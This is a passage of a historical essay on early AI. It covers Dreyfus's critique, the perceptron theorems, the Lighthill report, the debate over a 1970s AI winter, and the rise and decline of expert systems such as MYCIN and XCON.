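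Dreyfus argued that computers had succeeded at the parts of a task that involve following explicit rules through a list of possibilities, and that people mostly do something else. A good chess player notices that one area of the board looks promising before starting to count out moves. A listener understands an ambiguous sentence in the sense that fits the situation, usually without considering the others. AI researchers assumed that people did this by following rules quickly and unconsciously, and that enough rules would reproduce the ability. Dreyfus thought they had no evidence for this, and he took the stagnation of work on translation, games and problem solving as evidence against it.

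The error he had in mind later became known as the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple case is a first step on a continuous path to the full goal. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in Fortune that used the phrase and blamed the failures at the next step on the combinatorial explosion. The arithmetic above shows how a method that works easily at six steps can be hopeless at twenty. But a first step does sometimes lead to the full goal. Léon Dostert had compared the Georgetown-IBM test to Kitty Hawk, and aeroplanes did get from Kitty Hawk to regular passenger service. To know which comparison fits, one has to ask what the simple case left out and how fast the difficulty grows when it is added back.

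AI researchers seldom replied to Dreyfus, and the replies were mostly hostile. In 1967 a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat Dreyfus, to the delight of his opponents, and in 1968 Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert accused him in a memo of "a budget of fallacies". Dreyfus had partly provoked this by writing that various things were impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser points out that elsewhere in the same report Dreyfus makes clear that he means a computer programmed by the methods of the time, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. A program's victory over an ordinary player did not refute that claim. Muehlhauser finds that the replies often misrepresented Dreyfus, and judges the 1965 criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

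Muehlhauser reached this verdict fifty years later, and he admits that he can't read the report as someone would have in 1965. He thinks he might have shared the period's optimism if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. He expects that after 40 hours he would have ended up closer to doubters such as Claude Shannon and John Pierce. He gives less credit to the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out machine intelligence but never seemed to explain why it did not rule out intelligent brains as well.

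Shannon was more specific in the same year, suggesting that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, describable job. Deep learning runs on ordinary digital computers, but its networks have this property. The evidence supported Shannon's and Dreyfus's doubts about the methods then in use, but it did not support any broader conclusion.

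### Translation and perceptrons

Machine translation was one of two lines of research that lost most of their American support in the late 1960s. The ALPAC committee, sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported on the field in 1966, long after the dates Dostert had predicted for success. It found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser cites. Shannon had written in 1963 that really good translation would probably require computers with at least some primitive notion of what the text meant. SHRDLU could represent the meaning of sentences about blocks on a table, but nobody knew how to make a program do the same for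 chemistry or politics.

The case against perceptrons was mathematical. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines in which many small detectors each look at part of a picture, and a final unit weights and adds up their answers as Rosenblatt's perceptron did with its inputs. They asked what such a machine could never learn, whatever its weights. One of their examples was parity, or whether a picture has an odd number of dark points. If every detector misses at least one point, no set of weights will work, for the following reason:

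- Take one detector and a point it cannot see, and pair up all the pictures that differ only at that point. The detector gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair, but one picture is odd and the other even. Its answers to all the odd pictures therefore add up to the same sum as its answers to all the even ones.
- This holds for every detector, so the machine's weighted totals must also have the same sum over the odd pictures as over the even ones.
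- A machine that could tell them apart would put every odd picture above the threshold and every even picture at or below it. As there are equally many of each, the odd sum would have to be larger, which contradicts the previous step.

For a 400-point picture, the size Rosenblatt's Mark I used, at least one detector would need input from every point. The task that a single layer with two sensors could not do is the smallest case of the same theorem. Minsky and Papert showed that deciding whether a figure is in one piece also requires detectors that take input from more points as the picture grows.

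None of this applies to networks with several layers of adjustable units, which can compute parity. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would lead nowhere. Russell and Norvig hold the book responsible for the near disappearance of funding for neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM, the most widely adopted AI textbook of the 1970s, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned the approach. A rival text by Elaine Rich dismissed it in two sentences in 1983. Yet many-layered networks became the basis of deep learning. The theorems were correct, but the people who abandoned the approach had treated the limits of one early machine as the limits of all its successors, a mistake as natural as the first-step fallacy and, in this case, at least as harmful.

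### Lighthill's report and who wanted it

In Britain the trouble was partly about Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre, which was pressing for an American computer of the kind most US researchers used. Applications for AI grants were also increasing. Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, which funded most of this work, asked Sir James Lighthill of Cambridge for an outsider's view. John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* introduced Lighthill as a famous hydrodynamicist with a recent interest in biology. Lighthill charged the council £12.60 a day for 39 days' work.

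The review was less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's and Michie's papers to show that the council had steered it beforehand. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this "quite a strong steer". Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Communications of the ACM makes a stronger claim, that the review's purpose was to justify taking money away from Michie. Lighthill did not regret that result. In 1982 he wrote to the council's successor that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

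A verdict that the sponsor hinted at in advance is weak evidence, as is a demonstration on a task the builder picked, though Lighthill's arguments may still be good. The council printed his survey with four commentaries in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI into three categories: advanced automation (A), the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system (C), and a "bridge" between them, mostly the building of robots (B). Agar finds it ironic that this division closely resembles one that Michie himself had drawn up for the council in the 1960s.

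Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in automation and brain research. He compared AI's work in automation with ordinary engineering, which had already produced an aircraft landing system that inspectors approved only once they were convinced it would fail less than once in ten million times. He was much harsher about the work meant to bridge the two fields, and doubted that AI was a single subject. He generally attributed the disappointments to the combinatorial explosion. Programs escaped it, he wrote, only when people had built in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Rules of thumb also depended on human intelligence, so he thought their success was evidence against the more extreme hopes for AI. In a postscript, he remarked that "One swallow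 does not make a summer" while praising Winograd's program highly.

Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised comparing such predictions with the record of earlier ones, and he was right to distrust them. His own technical judgement that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" was less accurate, as banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the 1990s.

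The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. The psychologist Christopher Longuet-Higgins also thought that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, but he wanted more attention to the mind's software and less to the brain's hardware. Michie called Lighthill unqualified and hasty. McCarthy rejected the three categories, and wrote that anyone who took them seriously would find that most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". His objection has some force. A scientist who wants to know how any system, natural or artificial, can solve problems belongs in neither A nor C, and Lighthill's scheme made that work look like a mere bridge between them, with no purpose of its own. The government nevertheless ended support for AI in all but two universities, according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, and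 British confidence in the field stayed low for almost a decade.

### Was there a winter?

Many accounts now put a first AI winter between 1974 and 1980, based mostly on lost grants. Besides the cuts in translation, neural networks and British research, they point to the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. ARPA had given most of the money to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review or any promise of specific results. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding work not directly related to military needs.

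The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, doubts that these losses amounted to a winter. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the ACM, the main American computing society, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973 to 1,241, then reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It therefore grew faster during the supposed winter than before it, at about 23% a year. The term "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s, according to Google's word counts. Haigh suggests that a few elite laboratories felt any cuts most deeply, and that the field came to remember those years as bad for everyone because people from those laboratories went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs.

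His membership figures are good evidence of interest but weak evidence of funding, since joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. Part of the rise must also reflect the growth of computing. US universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, growth of about 20% a year, nearly as fast as SIGART's. But total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was attracting a growing share of people already in the profession. Nils Nilsson, a leading researcher of the period whose history of AI Muehlhauser cites, counts 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" and says the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. If Nilsson is right, even the funding record gives little support for a general winter.

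The evidence for the 1970s shows severe local losses, but not a sharp fall in both funding and interest across the whole field. Translation researchers in Washington and roboticists in Edinburgh lost their funding regardless of what was happening to SIGART.

Expectations of human-level general intelligence fell more widely. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, most researchers had grown cautious by the early to mid-1970s, although about a quarter of the computer scientists in a 1972 survey still expected human-level AI within twenty years. Danny Hillis, later a designer of supercomputers, remembered the MIT laboratory in 1974 as in a state of "explosive growth". When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, he found that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

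Researchers responded by working less on general methods of reasoning and more on giving programs knowledge of particular subjects, as DENDRAL's builders had done. Peter Hart, who had worked on the robot Shakey until ARPA's money for it ran out, turned to a program that applied geologists' knowledge.

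## The expert systems boom, 1980 to 1987

PROSPECTOR, the geology program Peter Hart turned to, was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. By the early 1980s, moving away from general methods of reasoning looked like a very good decision. Companies used expert systems, investors funded new firms to sell them, and governments in Japan, the United States and Europe announced research programmes.

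### Rules and the engine that runs them

Researchers at Stanford began work in about 1972 on MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on antibiotics, often before a laboratory had identified the organism behind an infection. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts: a knowledge base of facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine that works out what follows from them in a particular case. If-then medical rules appear on Babylonian tablets from before 650 BC, but no earlier AI program, including DENDRAL, had kept so much specialist knowledge so clearly separate from the procedures that used it. This separation let a doctor correct a rule without changing the engine.

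Suppose the knowledge base contains two rules:

Rule 1: if A, then B

Rule 2: if B, then C

An expert system's inference engine can apply its rules in either direction. Suppose Rule 1 is "if A, then B" and Rule 2 is "if B, then C." Forward chaining starts from the data, so given A, the engine concludes B and then C. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether C is true. The engine works back from C to B using Rule 2 and from B to A using Rule 1, then prompts the user to say whether A is true. The logic is the same, but backward chaining requests only facts that bear on the question, which helps when a busy doctor has to type them in.

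MYCIN mainly chained backwards. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several of its rules in English, and one of them, RULE037, works like this:

1. The program needs to know the class of an organism from the patient. It keeps a list of the rules that could settle each such question, and RULE037 is one of the rules for this question.
2. The rule has four conditions. The organism's exact identity must still be uncertain, and the organism must be gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic.
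3. A laboratory can report the last three, so the program asks the doctor for them. For facts that nobody could report directly, it would look for further rules and chain backwards again.
4. If all four conditions hold, the program records "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), with 0 for no evidence either way. Because few rules gave certainty, MYCIN couldn't stop at the first one that succeeded. It tried every rule that bore on a question and combined the results. Suppose, in an invented case, that one rule supports a diagnosis with certainty 0.7 because of a laboratory result, and another supports it with 0.4 because the patient has just had surgery. Then:

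combined certainty = 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

The first rule gives a certainty of 0.7, and the second closes four tenths of the remaining 0.3, which brings the total to 0.82. Taking the rules in the other order gives 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, which is also 0.82. Combining them this way is reasonable if they rest on separate facts. If both describe the same laboratory result, the second adds no evidence, and the certainty should have stayed at 0.7.

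Getting the rules was the slow part of building an expert system. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called the work "knowledge engineering", adapting Donald Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering". A knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what was wrong. Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN for his doctoral thesis, kept his two medical experts interested by quickly showing them what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

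### MYCIN against the doctors

The Stanford group had first tested MYCIN on blood infections, with encouraging results. But the judges in that test knew which advice came from the computer, and they disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The set had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case, and no more than three viral ones. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The human participants could use any books and had no time limit. The researchers added the treatment each patient had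 actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the hundred prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it was equivalent to his or her own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

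| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases (of 10) in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
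| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test by Yu and colleagues shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The judges also did not always agree on the right treatment, so a score of 65% does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In one case it prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done, but the other four marked it down because they wanted a second drug as well. The safest conclusion is that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis from a written summary. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

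This was a far better demonstration than SHRDLU's dialogue. An outsider chose the cases, nobody adjusted the program to suit them, the judging was blind, and the researchers published every score. It was good evidence for a narrow claim but almost no evidence about general intelligence. According to the instructions at the start of a June 1978 session, reproduced in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the program assumed that the user's patient might have an infection. Somebody had already examined the patient, suspected an infection and described the illness in answers that the program could use.

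MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. In 1976 Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues wrote that it was running in a research setting and would need further evaluation before routine use. In 1979 Yu and colleagues still wanted studies in a clinical environment, and did not yet know what the program would cost, how legal liability would work or whether doctors would accept it.

Part of the difficulty came from an early design decision. The group had first thought of a program that would watch prescriptions and warn of bad ones, which meant connecting three separate Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. They put off that problem by building a program that questioned the doctor instead. This was a sensible way to start a research project, but the doctor had to enter everything by hand. Senator adds that diagnosis is only a small part of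 a doctor's job, so even a program that did it perfectly would not have saved much work.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

Companies were persuaded to invest in expert systems by XCON, also known as R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the maker of VAX minicomputers. XCON did a routine job: it turned a customer's requirements into a configuration that the factory could build. The first release had 480 rules.

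XCON chained forwards, unlike MYCIN, because the two systems had different kinds of problem to solve. A doctor starts with a few suspected diseases and has to decide which facts are worth finding out. A computer order already contains the facts and offers no hypothesis to test, so it made sense to start from the data and let each conclusion trigger the next rule. The task also suited an expert system because DEC designed the parts itself, which made the program's domain almost as artificial as SHRDLU's table of blocks, although the parts were products that customers bought.

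According to Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems said that XCON had eliminated a long process of review and testing and cut months from delivery times. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted by Muehlhauser, attributes an estimated $40 million a year by 1986 to XCON alone. Both figures rest on DEC's own estimate of what it would have spent without the program, and DEC, which sold computers, had reason to publicize the savings.

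Even if the estimate was generous, XCON was in regular use on real orders, unlike any AI demonstration of the 1950s or 1960s. It was less clear how typical XCON was. Russell and Norvig report that DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which together saved an estimated $10 million a year. That averages about $100,000 per system, or one four-hundredth of the figure for XCON. Many small savings can still be worthwhile, but a manager who expected another XCON would probably have been disappointed.

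### The companies and the Japanese challenge

A company with a different problem could reuse an existing system's engine. Feigenbaum's group had removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the engine, which they called EMYCIN. Such a "shell" could in principle run rules about any subject. Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, IntelliCorp and McDermott's Carnegie Group sold shells, consulting or both. Feigenbaum cofounded three expert system companies. Hart, who founded Syntelligence with a colleague in 1983, later recalled that new ones seemed to form at a rate of one a week.

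Other firms sold hardware. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language for manipulating symbols. Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers, so Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, two companies that grew out of MIT, built expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp machines.

Estimates of the money involved depend on what they include. Senator puts investment in 1985 at about $1 billion. Russell and Norvig describe an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but they include robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. They also write that nearly every major US corporation had its own AI group and was using or investigating expert systems. Investigating them took little commitment, so this is better evidence of expectations than of deployment. By the late 1980s, the phrase "expert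 systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence".

Governments joined in because they were afraid of falling behind. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. It covered chip design as well as AI, and aimed partly to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a very successful campaign to persuade Americans that the project was a major economic threat. He argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in televisions and motorcycles, and would do the same in computing unless there was massive public investment in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He may well have been sincere, but he had helped to invent expert systems and his companies sold them.

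The main American responses were the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium meant to keep US industry competitive, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. DARPA, the military research agency formerly called ARPA, promised Congress direct military applications and chose a self-driving land vehicle as a test case. The plan assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, vision and language would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved, and the programme would also pay for better hardware.

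That assumption is open to the objection Lighthill had raised ten years earlier about the combinatorial explosion, which better hardware does little to overcome. Expert systems had avoided the explosion by relying on specialist knowledge, but nobody had yet written down the knowledge a vehicle needs to tell a shadow from a ditch.

Britain's Alvey programme, prompted by worry about Japanese industry, restored much of the support for AI that had disappeared after Lighthill's critical report, although researchers had only partly answered his scientific objections. European countries also set up a joint programme called ESPRIT.

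### What people were predicting

Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow systems and hardly at all about human-level general intelligence, though he calls the evidence mixed. In support of this view, he cites the writer Daniel Crevier, who remembered the news of expert systems as exciting precisely because broad artificial intelligence might still be many years away. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were based on projecting when computing power would reach estimates of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

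Press coverage was more cautious than its headlines. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough to genuine machine intelligence, but it was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In 1984 the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but also reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank thought the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

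The count of three forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser warns that the people who assembled the collection may have missed forecasts from outside their own circles. People can also expect a great deal of machines without publishing a date for human-level intelligence.

In their 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck criticised the faith that AI's founders had placed in chess. But Feigenbaum made a bold claim of his own, that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly capable professional. MYCIN, with almost 500 rules, and the first release of XCON, with 480, were some evidence for this. Each system would be narrow, but the claim applied to professionals in general. If 500 rules were enough for one profession, half a million would be enough for a thousand. Writing that many rules was feasible on paper, and the resulting systems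 would have changed the economy whether or not anyone called them general intelligence.

The national programmes don't fit neatly into Muehlhauser's two categories either. Understanding ordinary language and driving across open country are less narrow tasks than choosing an antibiotic, because people can mention anything in conversation and a driver can meet things that no rule-writer thought of. But a system that could do one of these tasks would still have been far from doing nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Japan and DARPA promised something in between, which was much harder than XCON and, as a ten-year goal, probably less realistic than either government realised.

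The clearest exception to Muehlhauser's reading was Cyc, a project led by Doug Lenat. Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. He proposed to write that knowledge down by hand, in a form that a program could reason with, and estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected that Cyc could then learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and might even invent new rules of thumb.

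Lenat's plan was therefore a route to something like general intelligence. It resembles I. J. Good's expectation in 1962 that the early stages would be the hard part and the machine could then be educated. The plan could work only if a program would eventually know enough to read unaided. Nobody had shown that this would happen, or that it would take 2,000 person-years of work rather than 20,000.

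The MCC consortium took on Cyc. Communications of the ACM reports that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but those figures may be for MCC as a whole. A team of 400 would have put in the full 2,000 person-years within five years, yet the knowledge base was still unfinished when Cyc left MCC in 1994.

On balance, Muehlhauser is right that few experts gave a date for human-level intelligence. People who list the 1980s as another time when experts expected it within a few years are therefore mostly counting a prediction that the experts did not make. Many experts did predict that hand-written rules would extend from a few well-chosen problems to most professional work, and that computer vision and language processing would soon be good enough for practical use. The boom is a fair test of those predictions.

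### The warning of 1984

By 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met in Austin, Texas, its annual meeting had begun to feel like a trade show. One panel there discussed whether expectations had risen too high. The transcript was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In it, the moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, used the phrase "AI winter" and said that "some" already used it. (John McDermott, XCON's author, also attended.) Popular accounts often credit the panel's warning of an AI winter to Schank and Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel.

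Drew McDermott described a worst case for five years ahead. DARPA's autonomous vehicles, Japan's project and every startup would fail, the big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to get money. He said he didn't think this, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, and he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. People who quote the scenario as a prophecy usually leave out these remarks.

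Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier, but not for the reason that later accounts give. He worried about big business and thought the press and the public irrelevant. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than anyone could train people for them, and some of the staff had done little more than read a book. When those groups produced less than their companies had hoped, he said, the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and research would suffer. He had met a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park entirely for expert system firms. The developer expected much more than a narrow tool. He believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew, and when Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, he replied that this was what expert systems were.

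Schank also admitted to a failed forecast. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. He now said he might not manage it in fifty. He also complained that too few people were still working on the problems that had changed his mind, because building products paid better. A DARPA representative had told him that there were too few researchers to spend all the agency's research money.

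The other panellists were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, with many failures but enough important successes to keep people interested. He thought government funding would hold up and probably increase. A member of the audience reminded him that DARPA had funded speech-understanding research from 1970 to 1975 and then cut it back severely. Ohlander put the chance of that happening again at "nil".

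B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter. He thought the real error was to see a few systems work and assume that larger versions, such as a program with 30,000 rules, would solve the remaining problems. He thought the most promising commercial problems needed a lot of knowledge and very little problem solving, and that the useful products would be about 10% AI and 90% other things, a description that fits XCON reasonably well.

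John McDermott doubted that inflated expectations would turn customers against expert systems. He considered four things customers might be wrong about: what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded, and how many mistakes the finished programs made. In each case he thought people would learn from the disappointment and carry on. When he talked to companies, he often proposed a more ambitious system than they did. One listener objected that some firms training their staff from a book and a tutorial did have high expectations, and controlled a lot of money.

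McDermott had a weaker answer when somebody asked for successful systems other than his own, which was "fast becoming ancient history". He named several, including the Drilling Advisor and a program that DEC's sales staff were beginning to use, but he did not know how regularly the companies outside DEC used theirs or how much money they saved. He said the list would be much longer in a few years. It did get longer, judging by DuPont's hundred systems, but in 1984 much of the case for the industry still rested on McDermott's program.

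Towards the end, a man from one of the fifty largest US companies tried to reassure the researchers. He said his firm had an AI group of four that knew very little AI and was looking for modest problems where the techniques could help. To keep expectations down, the group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems". Schank said he would be more comfortable if the man simply called them smart programmers working on hard problems, and that he wished he could get a follow-up in two years.

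## The collapse of the late 1980s and what it left behind

T. Grandon Gill gave Schank a follow-up of sorts in *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), though it took longer than two years and covered many companies. Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important subset of them by telephone and collected details of each. He found that most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

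Gill attributed the short lives of many systems mainly to managerial problems rather than to poor performance or poor financial returns. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed. Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok describe an extreme case at Mary Kay Cosmetics, where a team of managers and specialists developed packaging and set prices. Their expert system did this so well that the team came to meet only to approve its packaging solution. Later the team stopped using the system and went back to its old practices.

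We can't judge how bad a survival rate of one third is without the rate for ordinary business software of the same age. The "managerial" explanation is also partly technical, because losing a developer ends a program's use only if the program needs constant attention from someone who understands it, and expert systems often did.

Sales fell far short of forecasts. According to Gill, a market predicted to reach $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. But companies did not all give up at once. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers had appeared since 1986. Although such papers are good evidence that a company adopted a system, they are poor evidence that the company kept it. Sales figures were no more reliable. Cutter Information Corp.'s annual market review, *Where Does the U.S.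 Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), relied partly on vendors' self-reports and called its own method "less than scientific".

### Failing just outside the rules

John McCarthy gave a clear example of brittleness in 1984. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, he wrote, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy granted that a doctor would presumably know to treat the dehydration, but MYCIN's advice left this out, even though cholera is a bacterial infection and the program had done as well as Stanford's specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis.

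The weakness comes from how people write rules. A specialist states the conditions that vary from case to case and leaves out those that always hold in her own practice:

the rule as written: if A and B, then C

what the specialist means: if A and B, and nothing else is unusual, then C

Given the rule "if A and B, then C", an expert system's inference engine checks only A and B. In an unusual case, both may still be true, so the engine concludes C with its usual certainty. Nobody can fix the rule by adding the condition "nothing else is unusual", because that condition stands for an endless list of possible exceptions.

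Something similar happened to commercial systems that diagnosed faults in computer networks. In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, a reader called Jerry writes that in the mid-1990s these systems gave "completely absurd answers" to problems slightly beyond their rules, and that the best could process only a couple of network changes per second. Jerry worked for a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness, but Senator also lists unreliable results at the edge of a system's knowledge among the main reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology.

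### The cost of keeping XCON correct

A company can reduce brittleness by adding rules, and it has to change old ones whenever the world changes. XCON had started with 480. After seven years it had 6,200, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, and by 1989 it had more than 10,000. About half the rules changed every year:

6,200 × 0.5 = 3,100 rules a year, or about 60 a week

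DEC was therefore changing more than six times as many rules each year as the first release had contained. Rules also affect each other. The number of pairs that might interact is:

pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs of rules, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but anyone who changes a rule has to work out which ones do. Soloway and colleagues called XCON's performance satisfactory but said the system was becoming harder to change. DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language to make changes easier.

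Jerry, who had helped move XCON from research into use at DEC, remembers problems from early on. John McDermott would add what he had learned from an expert, and the program would go into an endless loop. Someone would search for hours for the cause, adjust the rules, and then find another loop. To control this, the programmers added a counter that forced rules to run in a fixed order. That gave up much of the advantage of an inference engine, which was supposed to choose the best rule by itself. Some of the hardest parts of the job ended up in ordinary Lisp code. Despite these problems, Jerry still thought XCON was quite useful.

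In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) judged that the quick, exploratory style of Lisp programming used for early systems such as DENDRAL suited small knowledge bases that did not need frequent changes. XCON's builders used a specialised rule language, but the system's knowledge base was large and changed often.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be about $6 million, well below the $40 million a year that DEC said it saved. DuPont's systems saved about $100,000 each on average, so one such employee per system would have wiped out the benefit. Companies that had bought expert systems because experts were scarce also needed AI specialists to maintain them, and a shortage of those specialists had driven up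 wages.

### Lisp machines and empty shells

The hardware companies failed for a different reason. A Lisp machine's processor labelled each piece of data with its type, such as number or list, and checked the labels while it did the arithmetic. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions to do the same. But Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, so they could spread the cost of new designs over many more machines and sell each one for far less.

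A lead in speed also runs out quickly if general-purpose chips improve faster. Suppose a special processor starts three times as fast and then stands still, while ordinary ones double in speed every 18 months. They catch up in:

1.5 years × log₂ 3 ≈ 2.4 years

Lisp Machine Incorporated went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics followed in 1993. These bankruptcies don't count against expert systems as a technique, because expert-system software moved to ordinary workstations and PCs, often rewritten in C, and cheaper hardware should have helped it spread.

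Software firms had other troubles. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis based partly on more than twenty interviews, blames inexperienced managers with an academic outlook, confusion between selling products and selling advice, and software that did not work with clients' existing systems. The firms also sold shells to customers who lacked the skill to fill them with knowledge. Senator agrees that customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge, because acquiring it was the main cost.

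An investor might have guessed this from Teknowledge's standard demonstration, which used about 40 rules to choose a wine for an imaginary meal. In Software Memories, an analyst recalls suggesting a more serious demonstration and being told that the company lacked the resources. He later thought he should have taken that answer as a warning that the technology was hard to use. Since companies show their best work, a trivial demonstration from a well-funded one is fairly good evidence of such difficulty.

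### Why databases did better

The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Both led to impressive prototypes in industrial and university laboratories, and their inventors won Turing Awards, computing's highest honour. Start-ups with close ties to universities then sold both as software platforms. Database companies thrived, and one, Oracle, became among the most successful businesses in the world.

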